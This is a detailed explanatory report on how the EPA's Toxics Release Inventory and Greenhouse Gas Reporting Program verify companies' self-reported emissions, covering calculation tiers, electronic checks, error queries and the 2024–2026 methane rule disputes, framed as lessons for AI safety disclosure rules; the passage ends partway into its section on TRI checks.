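# How the EPA checks self-reported emissions and toxic release data, and what carries over to AI safety disclosures

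## What the two programs collect and why checking is hard

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs two public databases of industrial pollution in the United States, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) and the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP). Nearly every number in them comes from the polluting companies themselves. Each plant works out what it released over a calendar year, a responsible person signs a statement that the report is true, and EPA publishes most of the figures under the plant's name. The TRI covers toxic chemicals released since 1987, and the GHGRP covers carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases emitted since 2010.

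People who design AI disclosure rules look at programs like these because AI developers also report on themselves. Some governments now require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to write and publish accounts of their models' risks and safeguards. The EPA programs are old enough that outsiders have tested the reported numbers, which provides some evidence about which checks catch which errors.

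### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The following August a plant in Institute, West Virginia, owned by the same American parent company, had a toxic leak that sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Americans who lived near chemical plants mostly had no way to find out what chemicals the plants held. Congress responded in October 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). Much of the act deals with emergency planning, but section 313 created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

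A facility must file a TRI report if it meets three conditions. First, it belongs to a covered industry. The program originally covered only manufacturing, but since the late 1990s it has also covered metal mines, coal- and oil-fired power plants, hazardous waste firms and a few others. Second, the facility has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees. Third, during the year it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in another way, such as a solvent. EPA has set far lower thresholds for substances that persist and build up in living things, such as 100 pounds for lead and 10 pounds for mercury.

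These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds of toluene has to file even if it releases none, while a plant that uses 9,000 pounds as a solvent does not, even if all of it evaporates.

For each chemical over the threshold, the facility files a separate form reporting the pounds it released to air, water and land, and the pounds it shipped elsewhere as waste. A 1990 pollution prevention law also requires it to report how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. "Release" is broader than in ordinary speech and includes waste rock that a mine piles up on its own land. The list covers about 800 chemicals and chemical categories, and roughly 21,000 facilities file by July 1 each year. Residents, journalists, local officials, researchers, investors and EPA use the results.

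No emission limit depends on the figures plants report to TRI. A plant can release a great deal without breaking TRI rules, as long as it reports what it released.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The GHGRP began with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2008, in which Congress gave EPA money and told it to write a rule for mandatory reporting of greenhouse gases across the economy. According to EPA's fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), the agency used section 114 of the Clean Air Act as its legal authority to require the reports. Section 114 lets EPA order the owners of emission sources to keep records and send in information. The agency published the rule on October 30, 2009. Its purpose, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) Implementation* (2023), was to improve understanding of where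 the gases come from and to guide policies for reducing them.

The usual reporting threshold is 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about what 5,400 American passenger cars emit. (In this unit, a ton of methane counts as the number of tons of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a set period.) Some kinds of facility must report no matter how much they emit. EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* lists the main gaps in the data: agriculture, most sources below the threshold, and the emissions that a company causes indirectly by buying electricity. The program also leaves out sinks, such as forests, that take carbon out of the air.

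Two groups of companies report to the GHGRP. Direct emitters, such as power plants, refineries and landfills, report what each facility emits. Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases report what would be emitted if someone burned or released everything they sold. Direct emitters account for about 3 billion metric tons a year, around half of US emissions. With suppliers included, EPA puts coverage at 85 to 90 percent. But when a gas company sells fuel to a power plant, the same carbon appears in both companies' reports, so adding the two groups' figures doesn't give a national total. For the part of the economy that only suppliers cover, such as cars and home furnaces, the GHGRP records fuel sales but not emissions from individual tailpipes or chimneys.

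About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and underground injection sites report each year, according to a rule notice in the Federal Register (2026). Reports are normally due on March 31 for the year before, and EPA publishes the data seven or eight months later. The 2026 documents list 47 categories of reporter, up from 41 on older EPA pages. This is probably because an April 2024 rule, listed in EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, added source categories starting with reports for 2025.

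States and cities use the data to find the large emitters in their area, and companies use them to compare their own plants with others. EPA has drawn on the reports for its national greenhouse gas inventory, which *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) describes as the most complete in the world.

### The proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting

EPA may soon end most of the GHGRP. On September 16, 2025, it proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 of the 47 source categories, with 2024 as the last year covered. For the remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, it proposed to drop local gas distribution companies permanently and suspend reporting for the other nine industry segments until the 2034 reporting year.

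When EPA announced that it was reconsidering the GHGRP, it described the program as the only mandatory information collection under the Clean Air Act that is not directly related to a potential regulation, and put the cost to industry at hundreds of millions of dollars. A group of states including Texas, Ohio and Florida went further, arguing in a comment letter posted by the South Carolina Attorney General that section 114 never gave EPA the authority to run such a program. The dispute is largely about how closely a data collection must be linked to a regulation. EPA had earlier described the program as a guide for future policies to reduce emissions, which is a loose link.

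Many of the companies that would no longer have to report asked EPA to keep the program. The National Security Archive (2026) found that ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those who filed comments in favor of preserving it. Industry groups also wanted more latitude in how they estimate and measure methane, which could make the reported numbers less accurate.

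EPA had planned to make a final decision on the repeal by March 2026 but has repeatedly delayed it. In February, after receiving more than 50,000 public comments, it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 data from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and said it expected to finish the main rule by July. It missed that date. On October 8, it issued an interim final rule that moved the reporting deadline again, to March 10, 2027, saying it needed more time to consider the comments (EPA 2026). As of early December 2026, it had not issued a final decision.

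The GHGRP therefore remains law, but no company has yet had to file a report for any year after 2024. If nothing else changes, companies will owe their 2025 reports on March 10, 2027 and their 2026 reports three weeks later. Some states have expanded their own reporting programs, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Researchers at the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative have saved a copy of the data in case EPA takes it down, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EDGI Spares Soon-Hidden Climate Data* (2026).

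The TRI has a firmer legal basis than the GHGRP. Congress specified in the statute who must report, above what quantities, and by what date, and it required EPA to keep a public database of the results. EPA therefore cannot abolish the program, even though its complaint that the GHGRP serves no particular regulation applies equally to the TRI. EPA can add or remove chemicals and industries by rule, and it can change the reporting thresholds if the new ones still capture a substantial majority of the releases. Even reducing the reporting requirements has proved hard. In 2006 EPA allowed more facilities to file a short form without quantities, but Congress reversed the change in 2009.

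There is a similar pattern within the GHGRP. Petroleum and gas is the only sector where Congress later legislated on the reports directly. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 imposed a charge on methane emissions and tied it to the reported data. Petroleum and gas is also the only sector whose reporting EPA proposed to suspend rather than remove, except for gas distribution companies, which EPA did propose to remove and which were exempt from the charge. Chemnick writes that a 2025 law put the sector's reporting on hold until 2034. According to EPA's fact sheet, the law postponed only the charge until 2034, and the pause in reporting is EPA's own proposal, which is still undecided.

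### Why EPA relies on the companies' own numbers

EPA can't measure most of this pollution itself, because a TRI or GHGRP figure covers a whole year and an inspector with an instrument sees only a day or two. For the TRI alone, EPA would need year-round readings for hundreds of chemicals leaving through stacks, drains, leaky valves and open tanks at some 21,000 sites. The company already has the fuel bills, purchase records and production logs, and it knows when it emptied each tank. Requiring the company to report also makes a named person answerable for the number, because that person has to sign for it.

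A more basic problem than the shortage of inspectors is that in most cases the company has not measured the pollution either. Typical figures in both databases are calculated, so an auditor has no measurement at the plant to check them against. With income tax, by contrast, the employer knows exactly what it paid and sends its own record to the tax authority, which can compare that record with the taxpayer's return. Some emissions do have a similar record. Many large power plants have instruments in their stacks that measure carbon dioxide continuously, and they report those readings to EPA under a separate rule.

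Congress and EPA dealt with this differently in the two programs. For the TRI, Congress let companies use whatever monitoring data they already had and, where they had none, "reasonable estimates." It also stated explicitly that the TRI doesn't require anyone to install a monitor. This was a sensible compromise for a law meant to inform neighbors, because it quickly covered hundreds of chemicals, many of which had no standard measurement method, and kept industry's costs down. The drawback is that two identical plants can lawfully report different amounts.

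EPA wanted the GHGRP to support policy, which requires comparing plants with each other and across years, so it specified the calculation methods in regulation. Companies can still generally choose among several approved methods, and can switch between years or mid-year if they meet the conditions for the new method. Calculation works well for burning fuel. Nearly all the carbon becomes carbon dioxide, so a good fuel record gives a good emissions figure. Emissions from methane leaks are much harder to calculate.

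### Four ways a report can go wrong

Self-reported data can be inaccurate in several ways, and a check that works well on one kind of failure can be useless against another. Suppose a plant burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas a year in its boilers and engines. At the standard rate of about 54 grams of carbon dioxide per cubic foot, it emits roughly 27,000 metric tons a year, just over the GHGRP threshold.

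1. *A missing report.* The manager forgets about the engines, adds up the boilers alone, gets 21,000 tons and concludes that the plant owes EPA nothing. Facilities decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them, and under the GHGRP a plant usually has to estimate its emissions before it can know. However clever EPA's checks on submitted reports are, they cannot catch this, because the plant has submitted nothing. EPA would need some other list of plants to compare against.

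2. *A mistaken calculation.* An engineer enters thousands of cubic feet where the form asks for millions, and the plant's emissions appear to have grown a thousandfold. Anyone who looks at last year's report will spot that. If the engineer instead counts one month's fuel bill twice, the total rises by about 8 percent, which could easily pass for a busy year.

3. *A method error.* The engineer follows the regulation exactly and the answer is still wrong. Gas engines let some methane through unburned, and if the approved factor assumes less of it than these engines really emit, the report will be correct under the rule and wrong about the air. Nobody at the plant has done anything improper. Redoing the arithmetic only reproduces the wrong number, so it takes a measurement made independently of the calculation to expose it.

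4. *A false figure.* The manager reads 500 million on the meter and enters 460 million, to look cleaner than a competitor. Everything downstream of that entry is consistent, so the report passes any test of its internal logic. To catch it, EPA would have to see the meter or the gas supplier's invoices, or hear from someone who works there.

Lies, mistakes and method errors are not always easy to tell apart. An entry of 460 million looks the same in a report whether the company lied or misread a dial, though the law treats the two very differently. If a company deliberately picks the approved method that gives the lowest total, and that total is too low, the result is a method error, not a lie. In the TRI, a mistaken calculation can be hard to distinguish from a method error because a company making a "reasonable estimate" often has no prescribed method to depart from.

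The four also affect the total differently when someone adds up the reports. Suppose 400 plants of equal size each make an independent, honest error of around 20 percent, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by something like 1 percent (20 divided by the square root of 400). If all 400 instead calculate correctly but use an approved factor that is 20 percent too low, the total is also 20 percent too low, no matter how many plants are added.

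## Rules on how emissions must be calculated

An EPA reviewer who doubts a plant's figure can only check how the plant calculated it, because nobody can go back and measure last year's emissions. That check is much easier if EPA told the plant how to do the calculation. In the GHGRP, EPA prescribes equations for each kind of source. Once a plant has chosen an approved equation and entered the inputs, there is one right answer, which anyone with the same inputs can reproduce. If two similar refineries report very different totals and neither has made a mistake, they must have burned different fuel or chosen different methods, and the reviewer can find out which.

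The equations are in Part 98 of Title 40 of the federal regulations, which has a separate subpart for each source category. For example, landfill operators model how fast buried waste decays, and cement makers calculate how much carbon dioxide limestone releases when heated. Subpart C covers fuel burned in boilers, engines and turbines, and is the easiest place to see how the rules work.

### Four methods for burning fuel

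*General Stationary Fuel Combustion Sources* (Subpart C) contains four methods for calculating emissions, which EPA calls tiers. This is the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

In Tier 1, the plant takes the amount of fuel it burned from its own records and multiplies it by two default numbers:

CO2 (metric tons) = 0.001 × fuel × heating value × emission factor

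The heating value is the energy in each unit of fuel, the emission factor is the kilograms of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, and 0.001 converts kilograms to metric tons. Tier 2 uses the same equation, but the plant replaces the default heating value with one measured from fuel samples in a laboratory. The plant must sample natural gas twice a year, at least four months apart, and coal once from every delivery lot.

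In Tier 3, the plant calculates emissions from the fuel's carbon content rather than its energy content. It measures how much carbon the fuel contains and multiplies by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule to the weight of its carbon atom. In Tier 4, the plant measures the gas in the stack instead of the fuel. Instruments record the carbon dioxide concentration and gas flow every hour, and the plant adds up the resulting hourly emissions.

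The methods a plant can use depend on its size and fuel. A unit rated at up to 250 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour can generally use Tier 1 for any fuel on EPA's list. A larger unit can still use Tier 2 if it burns natural gas or light fuel oil, but one that burns mainly coal generally needs Tier 3 or 4. This makes sense because coal varies more than natural gas. Pipeline gas is much the same everywhere, and EPA's *Subpart C Methodologies* (2017) describes the default numbers as often very accurate for it. But by the defaults, a short ton of bituminous coal produces about 2,330 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a short ton of subbituminous coal about 1,680, so an estimate for a large boiler burning mixed coal could be far off.

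EPA requires Tier 4, the direct measurement method, only for units that already have certified stack monitors of some kind because of another regulation or a permit. A plant with such units may have to add a carbon dioxide monitor, while a plant with no monitors can keep calculating its emissions.

### One boiler, several answers

Take the plant that burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas a year, and suppose it all goes to one boiler. Running steadily, the boiler would use about 59 million Btu an hour. Assuming its rated capacity is also below 250 million, the plant may use any of the four tiers. The default heating value for natural gas in Subpart C is 0.001026 million Btu per cubic foot, and the default emission factor is 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. Under Tier 1, then:

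500,000,000 × 0.001026 = 513,000 million Btu

513,000 × 53.06 × 0.001 = 27,220 metric tons

Suppose a laboratory finds that this plant's gas is a little richer than the national average, with a heating value of 0.00105 million Btu per cubic foot, a carbon content of 74 percent by weight and a molecular weight of 17.2. The Tier 2 result rises in proportion to the heating value. For Tier 3, the plant first converts cubic feet to mass. One kilogram-mole of gas fills 836.6 cubic feet at 60°F, so the boiler burned about 10.28 million kilograms. Of that, 7.61 million kilograms was carbon, and multiplying by 44/12 gives the mass of carbon dioxide.

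| Method | Source of the fuel quantity | What the plant measures about the fuel | Result (metric tons of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Company records | Nothing | 27,220 |
| Tier 2 | Company records | Heating value | 27,857 |
| Tier 3 | Calibrated meter or billing meter | Carbon content and molecular weight | 27,892 |

The three results differ by up to about 2.5 percent, although the boiler's operation was the same in each case. Tier 4, which uses stack monitors, could change the figure more. If the monitors average 8.5 percent carbon dioxide and 706,000 cubic feet of gas an hour, the annual total is about 27,200 tons, but a flow monitor that reads 5 percent high would raise it to about 28,600. For a clean, uniform fuel, direct measurement is not obviously better than a good fuel record. EPA considers stack monitors the most accurate method for mixed fuels such as household garbage.

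A 2.5 percent gap rarely matters unless a plant is near the reporting threshold. A plant that burns 465 million cubic feet would calculate emissions of about 25,300 tons with the default heating value and 24,700 with a measured value of 0.001, so its choice of method could determine whether it has to report.

EPA limits a plant's freedom to choose the methods and samples that give the lowest emissions figure. A plant that routinely samples its gas as often as Tier 2 requires, or gets such results from its supplier, may not go back to the Tier 1 default. If it samples more often than it has to, it must use every valid result. Plants whose gas bills are in units of heat may stay in Tier 1, but they get much the same answer as in Tier 2 because the bill already reflects the heating value. The rule does not stop a small plant from deciding not to sample.

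EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification* notes that the choice of method may depend on what monitoring equipment a plant already has. Plants can also switch methods, but they must explain a mid-year switch in writing. Anyone who sees a plant's reported emissions fall by 2 percent should therefore check whether its method changed before crediting the plant with a cut.

### Meters, missing readings and the written plan

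eCFR's *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements* sets general requirements for all reporters on the quality of the inputs. Where a subpart calls for a calibrated flow meter, the meter's error must not exceed 5 percent of the true value at any test point. Some types of meter are tested differently, with a limit of 2 percent of full scale on each sensor. If a meter fails, the company must treat its readings as invalid from the hour of the failed test until the meter passes one.

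The five percent limit is not very strict. For the boiler, it amounts to 25 million cubic feet of gas, or about 1,360 tons of carbon dioxide, which is twice the gap between Tier 1 and Tier 3. The limit also doesn't apply where the rule lets a plant take its fuel quantity from company records, as Tiers 1 and 2 do.

EPA also exempts the meters that fuel suppliers use for billing, as long as the supplier and the plant have no owner in common. This is sensible because the supplier loses money if its meter reads low, and the customer will complain if the bill is too high. The gas bill is one of the few inputs for which an outside party keeps its own record and has a reason to get it right, much as an employer does for wages.

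Instruments break and people forget to take samples, so Part 98 also has rules for filling gaps in the data. If the plant misses a heating-value sample, it uses the average of the samples before and after. If it loses fuel or stack readings, it makes its best estimate from other data, such as how much steam the boiler produced or how many hours it ran. The company must report every quantity it filled in this way, and for how many hours, so EPA can see how much of a report is estimated. A company that could fill gaps without saying so would have less reason to fix a broken meter.

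Finally, each company must keep a written monitoring plan. The plan lists the job titles of the people responsible for the data, explains how they collect it, and describes how the company maintains and repairs its instruments. The company doesn't send the plan to EPA but must produce it in an audit, along with the data behind each calculation. It must keep these records for three years, or five if it uses EPA's software for checking confidential inputs. The plan lets an auditor compare what the company did with what it said it would do, even if the engineer who compiled the report has left.

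Calculation rules don't stop a manager from reading 500 million cubic feet on the meter and entering 460 million. The Tier 1 equation, applied correctly to that entry, gives 25,042 tons. But a prescribed method does leave fewer ways to falsify a report. If the method is approved and the arithmetic is right, any false figure must be in an input, and there should be a bill, laboratory result or meter log that contradicts it.

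### Reasonable estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory

The TRI has no equations of this kind. The law allows plants to use existing data or a reasonable estimate and requires no new monitoring, so each plant picks its own method. *Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts* (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), a memo in EPA's rulemaking file, lists monitoring data, mass balance and emission factors as the usual choices. The plant marks on the form which kind of method it mainly used but keeps the calculation in its own files.

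Mass balance estimates emissions by subtracting the amount of a chemical a plant can account for from the amount it started with. Suppose a furniture factory uses 40,000 pounds of toluene as a solvent and ships 12,000 pounds away in waste drums. It assumes the other 28,000 pounds evaporated and reports that amount. An identical factory instead uses a published emission factor of 0.6 pounds evaporated per pound used, and reports 24,000 pounds. Both have probably complied with the law, and a reviewer who sees only the two forms cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

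Mass balance works well when most of the chemical escapes, but badly when little does. A chemical plant might process a million pounds of a substance and find 990,000 pounds in its product, which leaves a release of 10,000 pounds. If its measurement of the product is off by 1 percent, the true release could be almost nothing or nearly 20,000 pounds. The GHGRP's Tier 3 is also a mass balance, of carbon, but it avoids this problem because nearly all the carbon in the fuel goes up the stack, so the plant doesn't have to calculate its emissions as a small difference between two large amounts.

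Grogan-McCulloch's memo concludes that EPA would be much less able to check greenhouse gas reports if it verified them the way it verifies TRI reports. A GHGRP reviewer can check whether a plant used the right equation and used it correctly. A TRI reviewer has to show that an estimate was unreasonable, or that the plant ignored better data it already had, which is harder. But a TRI reporter that knows a published factor is wrong for its plant can use something better, while a GHGRP reporter often has to use the factor in the rule even when it is inaccurate.

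### When the emission factor is too low

EPA typically calculates an emission factor by taking test results from a sample of plants and averaging the pollution per ton of product or unit of fuel. It then publishes the factor for others to use. Because it is an average, even a good factor will be too low for many individual plants. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Emissions Factors Development and Management* (2006) reports that factors accounted for about 80 percent of emissions reporting nationally.

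The inspector general, EPA's internal auditor, found that the agency had made progress in developing emission factors since an earlier review, but that people were using them for decisions they were too crude to support. In petroleum refining, wood products and ethanol, misuse of emission factors had helped leave more than a million tons of pollution uncontrolled. A plant that calculates its emissions with a low factor can appear too small to need a strict air permit, and so never install the equipment the permit would have required. The review covered air pollution in general, not the TRI or the GHGRP, but both programs also depend on emission factors.

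Under the GHGRP, an error in EPA's own table could make a plant underreport its methane even if the plant's arithmetic was correct. For natural gas, the default methane factor in Subpart C is 0.001 kilograms per million Btu, which is reasonable for a boiler, but some gas engines let far more methane through unburned. AP-42, EPA's long-standing handbook of emission factors, gives about 0.57 kilograms for one common type, the four-stroke lean-burn engine, which is more than 500 times as high. Suppose engines like that burn 100 million of the plant's 500 million cubic feet of gas. Their calculated methane emissions are about 0.1 tons a year with the default factor and 58 tons with the handbook factor. Those 58 tons have about the same warming effect as 1,600 tons of carbon dioxide and would add 6 percent to the plant's total.

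In 2024, EPA stopped letting oil and gas facilities use the default for gas engines and turbines. Facilities in other industries still have to use it, so a gas company and a paper mill with identical engines would report very different amounts of methane.

### The 2024 rewrite for oil and gas

The engine factor was part of a larger revision to Subpart W, which covers petroleum and natural gas. For many methane leaks, companies counted their valves and connectors and multiplied by an average leak rate. This method gives the same result whether or not a company repairs its leaks, and it misses the rare big failures. Researchers using aircraft and satellites kept finding more methane than the companies reported.

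In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress gave EPA two years to revise its calculation rules. Under the new rules, reports had to rest on empirical data and accurately reflect total methane emissions, and companies had to be able to submit their own measurements to show how much they owed under the new methane charge (EPA 2024). Congress had a practical reason to pair the charge with better measurement. If companies calculated emissions by counting valves, a company that fixed its leaks would still owe the same amount.

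The charge applied only to facilities that reported more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent under Subpart W and also exceeded a limit on methane emissions relative to the amount of oil or gas they handled (EPA, 2024). It started at $900 per metric ton of methane for 2024 and was to reach $1,500 for 2026. With that much money at stake, the choice of method matters more than it did for the boiler. Companies will want to measure if they expect it to lower their bill and will otherwise prefer the default, so optional measurement can make the industry's total less accurate even when every measurement is right.

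EPA published the revised Subpart W in May 2024. According to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule*, a statement of the rule's costs and purpose, the revision added sources that companies had not been reporting, including tanks of produced water (the water that comes up with oil and gas), hatches left open on storage tanks, and large one-off releases. Oil and gas producers also had to report each site separately instead of combining all their wells in a geological basin. This makes reports easier to check, because an aircraft can measure a single site more easily than a whole basin. EPA put the extra cost at about $184 million a year, nearly all of it labor, with no capital spending. It evidently expected companies to spend mostly on collecting data and doing calculations, and little on new instruments.

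The revision also used evidence from outside the companies. Under a separate air pollution rule, EPA had created a Super Emitter Program, in which certified third parties look for very large leaks. EPA required operators to quantify the emissions found this way and include them in their annual reports. This was unusual for a self-reporting program, because an outsider's observation could change what a company had to report.

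Companies expected their reported methane to rise, though estimates differ widely. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes one industry consultant who predicted in 2025 that some companies' figures would rise four- to tenfold, and another who told a gas industry conference in spring 2026 to expect an increase of roughly 16 percent. These forecasts may not conflict, since the first covered only some companies. The large gas producer EQT has already cited the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Such increases mostly reflect emissions that the old methods left out and don't mean that more gas is leaking, so the 2025 figures are a poor comparison with earlier years.

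### What became of the charge and the new methods

No one has paid the charge. In March 2025, four months after EPA published its rule for collecting it, Congress overturned the rule with a joint resolution, and EPA told companies they would not have to submit the filings due that September. The charge itself remained in the statute, and Congress postponed it to 2034 later that year.

The new calculation methods formally survived. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, EPA (2025) denied several requests to reconsider parts of the revised Subpart W. Oil and gas companies tried again under the Trump administration. Documents that the National Security Archive obtained through the Freedom of Information Act show that the industry privately pressed EPA for looser methane requirements while publicly asking it to save the GHGRP. Santarsiero reports that an energy analyst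 warned a closed trade group meeting in 2023 that the rule would be a "major PR headache."

Companies can have honest reasons to object to a reporting method, such as its cost or a factor that overstates their emissions. Whether or not its objections are honest, a company that has to show investors or foreign buyers an emissions figure benefits commercially from a federal program that gives the figure credibility, and benefits more if the method produces a low number. Fieldnotes' *‘And Not Much More’*, a September 2026 investigation by a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, goes further and accuses companies of working with the administration to keep up a pretense of methane regulation while removing the parts with any force.

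On October 27, 2026, EPA proposed to abolish the Super Emitter Program. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency cites legal concerns, questions whether the program is necessary, and argues that operators already get timely information about large leaks from other sources. Without the program, certified outsiders would lose their formal way to get a leak into a company's report, and EPA would depend more on operators to find and disclose their own worst leaks.

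Most of the revised methods first apply to the reports for 2025, which EPA has postponed. If the agency suspends oil and gas reporting before those reports are due, it may never receive a full set of reports that use the new methods.

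## Electronic checks on submitted reports

Because EPA prescribes the equations for greenhouse gas reports, it can leave much of the checking to software. A program can redo every plant's arithmetic, compare the result with last year's report and with similar plants, and send only the unusual results to a person. But the software has no access to the plant's meter, so it can miss a wrong number that looks plausible.

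### From data entry to submission

Companies file GHGRP reports through a website called the Electronic Greenhouse Gas Reporting Tool, or e-GGRT. Most type their figures into web pages or fill in a spreadsheet and upload it. If a plant has reported before, the site can carry over last year's list of boilers and fuels, which makes it harder to forget one. As an engineer enters the fuel data, the site calculates and displays the resulting emissions. An engineer who disagrees with the result can enter a different figure.

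EPA's *Introduction to e-GGRT System Overview* (2025), a set of training slides for reporters, describes four kinds of warning. A screen error means that the page is missing required information, and the user can't save the page until it is added. A critical error, marked with a stop sign, usually means that an item is incomplete or a value is impossible. It is a stopper check, so the company can't submit the report until it fixes the problem. A data quality message, such as a warning that a value is outside the expected range, doesn't prevent saving or submission. The fourth kind comes from checks that compare one part of the report with another, or with earlier years, so these checks run only when data entry is complete.

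Before submitting, the company can comment on each remaining warning. Comments are optional, but EPA tells companies that they may prevent questions later. For example, one sentence may be enough to explain that a boiler burned twice as much gas as the year before because the factory added a night shift.

Most of the warnings are only advice. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* compares them to the alerts tax software gives about possible problems before a taxpayer files. This seems the right choice, because a plant's unusual numbers are sometimes correct, and if the reporting site blocked every unusual number, honest reporters would be pushed to enter wrong ones. When the company is satisfied, its designated representative, the person it has authorized to sign, certifies and submits the report.

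### Five checks after submission

After submission, EPA runs a second set of checks, many of them too complex to run earlier. Some apply to every report and others only to one industry. EPA describes five types of check without giving thresholds, so the examples below assume reasonable ones. They use the boiler that burned 500 million cubic feet of natural gas and emitted 27,220 metric tons of carbon dioxide, as calculated with the Tier 1 equation. They also assume that its rated capacity is 100 million Btu an hour.

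A *range check* compares a single value with its expected limits. EPA's example is annual operating hours, which should be between 0 and 8,784, the number of hours in a leap year. For the boiler, a range check would catch an entry of 500 billion cubic feet instead of 500 million, or a heating value entered in the wrong units, as 1,050 instead of 0.00105. It would probably not catch an entry of 50 million cubic feet, which is normal for a smaller boiler.

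A *statistical check* identifies outliers among similar facilities. Suppose the plant uses Tier 3 and its laboratory finds that the gas is 74 percent carbon, but the engineer types 64. The calculated emissions fall from about 27,900 tons to 24,100, or 48 grams per cubic foot of gas. Some industrial gases contain that little carbon, so the entry could pass a broad range check. But most plants that burn pipeline gas report around 54 grams, so this one would stand out.

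An *algorithm check* tests whether the numbers in a report are consistent, such as whether the four quarters add up to the annual total. If the engineer replaced the site's calculation with a figure typed by hand and swapped two digits, the report would show 22,720 tons instead of 27,220, and a program that redid the calculation would find the mismatch. EPA could also compare reported fuel use with the boiler's capacity. At full capacity all year, this boiler could burn about 854 million cubic feet, so if the report lists 900 million, either the fuel figure or the capacity figure is wrong.

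An *outside data check* compares the report with data the same facility reported elsewhere, such as to the Department of Energy. Suppose the plant also generates electricity and reported 500 million cubic feet of gas to that department. If the manager entered the false 460 million in the EPA report, the two figures would conflict. Of the five checks, this one is the most likely to expose a modest lie. It fails if the plant files no second report, or if the manager gives the same false figure in both.

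A *year-to-year check* flags large changes in the same item. It would catch the entry of 50 million cubic feet that passed the range check, provided the boiler burned about 500 million the year before. It would also catch some omissions. If the plant burns gas in both boilers and engines, and a new engineer forgets the engines, reported emissions might drop from 27,000 tons to 21,000. The check would miss this omission if the plant had left the engines out since its first report.

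Comparing reports with earlier years also helps EPA notice some missing ones. A plant that has been reporting can't normally stop the first time it falls below the threshold. It may stop after five consecutive years below 25,000 tons or three below 15,000, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (Renewal)*, a filing that estimates the program's paperwork costs. EPA therefore has a list of plants from which it expects a report or an explanation, but the list doesn't include plants that should have reported and never have.

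### The query and the 45-day rule

EPA staff manually review each flag and decide whether it indicates a likely error. If it does, they write to the company through a correspondence folder in e-GGRT. In a normal year, staff start sending these queries in early May, about five weeks after reports are due.

The company then has 45 days either to submit a corrected report or to show EPA that there is no error or that the error is not substantive. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, defines a substantive error as one that affects the reported quantity of emissions or prevents EPA from verifying the data. The definition sets no minimum size, so read literally it covers an error of a single ton. A company that discovers a substantive error itself also has 45 days, counted from the day of discovery.

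If the company asks for more time before the 45 days are up, it automatically gets another 30. To go beyond 75 days, it must ask again before the extra 30 run out and show that it can't practicably collect and process the data sooner. EPA can't extend the period past 180 days from its first notification. Time spent waiting for EPA to answer a question counts toward the deadline, so EPA's help desk tells companies to request an extension even if the agency is causing the delay.

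For a query sent on May 5, the ordinary deadline would be June 19, the automatic extension would end on July 19, and the 180 days would run out on November 1. According to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Data Overview* (2024), an internal briefing, the agency freezes the data after companies resubmit and before it prepares the public release, usually in the fall. Most corrections should therefore reach the published data, but one that takes the full 180 days could miss that year's release.

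### How many reports draw a query

For the first reporting year, 2010, EPA wrote about 1,400 checks and followed up with about 2,360 of the 6,700 facilities that reported, or 35 percent. For 2011, it added 1,000 checks for industries in their second year of reporting and about 1,300 for industries reporting for the first time, bringing the total to roughly 3,700. That year it followed up with 3,440 of about 8,000 facilities, or 43 percent. According to Grogan-McCulloch's memo, the source of these figures, the two years of checking found thousands of potential errors and led to many corrected reports.

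The memo doesn't give the number of flagged facilities that had made a mistake, so the queries can't be counted as confirmed errors. The increase in 2011 doesn't show that the data got worse, because EPA had more than doubled its checks and whole industries were reporting for the first time. Still, all of these reports carried a signed statement that they were accurate, and Grogan-McCulloch concludes from the experience that certification without checking would not be enough.

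The counts are from the program's first two years, and companies have had more than a decade since then to learn the forms. In later descriptions, EPA mentions "thousands of checks" but doesn't say how many facilities its staff contact as a result. The agency also works to prevent errors, and by the time of its renewal filing it had held more than 140 training webinars and answered about 40,000 help desk questions.

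According to the filing, the whole program costs EPA about $9.9 million a year, or roughly $1,200 for each facility or supplier that reports. That covers the website and the help desk as well as the checking. The companies' costs come to about $95 million. Once EPA has written a check, running it on 8,000 reports costs little more than running it on one, and most of the continuing work is reading the flags and writing to companies.

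### How EPA checks toxic release reports

The TRI program uses a similar sequence of checks, backed by weaker rules. Since 2013, facilities have had to file through EPA's TRI-MEweb software, which prevents some common errors and warns about others. After the July 1 deadline, EPA staff review the submissions in two rounds, which the agency's *TRI Data Quality Process* describes.

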